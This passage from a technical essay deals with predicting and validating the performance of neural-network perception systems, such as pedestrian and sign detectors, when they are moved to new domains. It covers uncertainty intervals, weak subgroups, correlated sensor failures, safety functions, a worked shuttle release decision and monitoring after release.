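O'Brien and colleagues left confidence intervals for their predictions to future work in 2019, and their embedding map has none either. Part of the interval is easy to calculate. If p_c is the share of the M new images in region c, g_c the failure rate there in testing, n_c the number of test images in the region and ĝ the prediction, the variance is about

Σ p_c² g_c(1 − g_c)/n_c + (Σ p_c g_c² − ĝ²)/M.

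The first term comes from the limited number of test images and the second from the limited number of new ones. For the one-question tree described earlier, which predicted a failure rate of 18.5 per cent, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

This is too optimistic, because the program chose the question to separate failures from successes on these same test images. The failure rates of the two leaves will tend to be closer on new images. Growing the tree on half of the test images and measuring the rates on the other half would avoid this bias.

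The formula also assumes that the network fails as often in each region as before, which can cause far larger errors, such as the 29 points for one melanoma network. To estimate these errors, a company needs results from other domains. Suppose it has predicted the network's performance in k past domains and checked each prediction against labelled data. If the new domain is like a random draw from the same population, the chance that the prediction error there will exceed all the earlier ones is 1/(k + 1), so reducing this chance to 5 per cent takes 19 past domains. O'Brien and colleagues tried their pedestrian detector on two outside collections, which leaves a chance of one in three. The chance is higher for a company that starts in easy markets and moves on to harder ones.

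Dependable use still requires a method whose 95 per cent intervals contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 natural changes of domain and are narrow enough to base a release decision on. Rosenfeld and Garg's lower limits on accuracy held often enough in most of their trials, but were typically 15 points below the true accuracy.

### Weak groups behind a good average

If wheelchair users make up 5 per cent of the pedestrians a detector encounters, and it misses 15 per cent of them but 1 per cent of everyone else, its overall miss rate is 1.7 per cent. It would pass a limit of 2 per cent while performing badly for wheelchair users. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, Dietterich says that machine learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

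A company that sets the same requirement for every group soon runs out of data. Hawkins's sign detector has to perform well across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations, with about 30 images for each. With 43 kinds of sign, there are more than 74,000 combinations, which is more than the number of images, although some combinations cannot occur in reality. Even if the detector got all 30 images for one set of conditions right, its failure rate under those conditions could be almost 10 per cent.

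One way to use less data is to assume that each condition adds its own fixed amount of difficulty. A statistical model then estimates 16 numbers instead of 1,728. The model will miss cases where two conditions are much harder together than separately. Hawkins's developers therefore ask experts which combinations are especially hard and add images of those, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Neither approach helps a group that nobody recorded, such as patients with dark skin in a collection of skin images that does not list skin colour.

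### From a component to a whole system

The same error rate can be harmless or dangerous depending on how the errors are distributed. A network that misses every stop sign in one frame out of 20 would meet Hawkins's requirement of 95 per cent of frames, and those misses hardly matter. A network that detects 19 out of every 20 signs in every frame where they appear, but never detects the twentieth, would also meet it, and the car would drive through the junction at that sign without stopping.

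Backup sensors raise a similar problem. If a camera and a second sensor each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians, independently of each other, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. But suppose that all the misses happen in heavy rain, which falls 5 per cent of the time, and that each sensor then misses 20 per cent of pedestrians. Each still misses 1 per cent overall, but both miss the same person in

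0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2 per cent

of cases, or once in 500. The prediction needed here is how often both sensors will fail together in the new domain, and two separate predictions cannot supply it.

A network's outputs can also change its later inputs. A robot that steers slightly wrong may reach a position that none of the tests covered and make a larger mistake there. Testing on recorded images cannot reveal how such errors build up, because the images show what happened when someone else was in control. The National Academies committee describes methods for evaluating an integrated system in its real setting as "largely a green field".

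System design can also greatly reduce harm without any change to the network. In the 2019 robot simulation, all the collisions happened when the goal was at 38.47 inches or beyond, so O'Brien and colleagues added a rule that kept the network from receiving any goal beyond 37.97 inches. The robot could still move past that point. In 100,000 new simulations, the share of harmful failures fell from 5.47 to 0.007 per cent. Success rose from 90.35 to 95.19 per cent because the robot now waited for the obstacle to pass and then usually reached the real goal.

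The researchers call such a rule a safety function. This one worked well because a single number separated safe goals from dangerous ones, which is unlikely on a street. They also tested it only under the original conditions. A company that adds a safety function has to repeat its tests before predicting performance elsewhere, because the old results came from the system without it.

### A release decision

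Suppose a company wants to run driverless shuttles in a new city, and its engineers have worked out that the detector may miss at most 3 per cent of pedestrians. They know the shares for the new city and have test results from their old one.

| Condition | Share of pedestrians | Missed in tests | Contribution to the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 70% | 1% | 0.7 points |
| Night, lit street | 20% | 4% | 0.8 points |
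| Night, unlit street | 6% | 15% | 0.9 points |
| Snow | 4% | Not tested | 0 to 4 points |

The predicted miss rate is 2.4 per cent with an unknown share of 4 per cent, so the true rate should lie between 2.4 and 6.4 per cent. The limit falls inside this range, so whether the detector meets it depends on how well it performs in snow. If the other figures are right, the detector can miss up to 15 per cent of pedestrians in snow and still meet the limit. The company could test this with 60 labelled pedestrians from any snowy city, if the camera is the same and snow affects the detector similarly there. If the detector misses four or fewer, the company can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate in snow is below 15 per cent.

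If the limit were 2 per cent, labelling snow images would be pointless, because the other three conditions already exceed it. The company would have to improve the detector or restrict where and when the shuttles run.

Even with the limit at 3 per cent, a prediction of 2.4 per cent is not enough for a release, because the gap is only 0.6 points and the detector in the 2021 pedestrian study did up to about 10 points better or worse than predicted on outside collections. The company also needs a random sample of labelled pedestrians from the new city, which it can collect with a human driver at the wheel. The sample size depends on the restrictions on the shuttles. If they stay in the depot when it snows, the predicted miss rate is 2.4/0.96 = 2.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that a true rate of 2.5 per cent is below 3 per cent, the company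 needs about 6,800 labelled pedestrians. If the shuttles also avoid unlit streets at night, the predicted rate is 1.5/0.90 = 1.7 per cent, and about 850 are enough.

Restricting the domain is therefore the better choice when a rare condition causes much of the risk. Here, 6 per cent of pedestrians are on unlit streets, but they make up more than a third of the predicted misses. ISO 21448 includes functional restrictions among its measures for reducing risk. Collecting labels is better when the condition is too common to exclude, or when the detector may well prove good enough.

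A restriction works only if the shuttle can detect the forbidden condition. In Hawkins's example, the program that prepares the images can reject those that are too dark or too noisy and put the vehicle into a safe state. Tests can supply the threshold. The developers in the example found that their detector met its requirement up to a haze level of 0.5.

Restricting a system that only assists a driver can also lead to deaths. An emergency brake that detects 85 per cent of pedestrians on unlit streets may be much better than no emergency brake, unless drivers pay less attention because they trust it.

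### Monitoring after release

ISO 21448 also requires a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). For a company that used NGP, this monitoring is the first real check on the prediction. Before release, the company should write down the share and the miss rate it expects for each condition, because it can't tell from the total alone what went wrong.

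Suppose that the shuttles run only by day and on lit streets at night. The predicted miss rate was 1.7 per cent, but the measured rate is about 2.5. One possible cause is that half the pedestrians appear at night instead of the expected 22 per cent, while the separate miss rates for day and night are as predicted. The company can then correct the shares and recalculate the prediction. Another possible cause is that the shares are right but the detector misses 8 per cent of pedestrians at night instead of 4. In that case, the old test results do not apply to this city, and every prediction based on them is in doubt.

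Some labels take very little human effort to collect after release. The National Academies committee points out that the true paths of cars and pedestrians are known within seconds of a system forecasting them. Similarly, a detector that misses a pedestrian at 60 metres may detect the same person at 20, and the later detection can be used to label the earlier frame. But a pedestrian whom it misses in every frame produces no such label. If the company relied on these labels alone, it would overlook the worst failures, so people also have to check a random sample of the footage.

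Dietterich recommends counting near misses, which can reveal a new type of failure before anyone is hurt. Sensors can record when a vehicle comes too close to something, but they can miss cases where the distance stayed safe only because someone else reacted. If a pedestrian sees a car coming and jumps aside, the car may record only that it kept the required two metres. To detect the danger, a program would have to calculate what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved. Dietterich suggests this as a topic for a doctoral thesis, so no finished method seems to exist.

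When monitoring finds something new, the committee wants developers to collect data on it and retrain the system. They then have to repeat their tests and make new predictions. ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and approving a system again after retraining.

Monitoring can show within weeks that a predicted miss rate was wrong, but it reveals little about the death rate. A fleet of 100 shuttles, each running ten hours a day, covers 365,000 hours in a year. At the rate Dietterich considers acceptable for a lorry, we would expect 0.004 deaths in that time. Even at 100 times that rate, the fleet would have about a 70 per cent chance of completing the year without a death.
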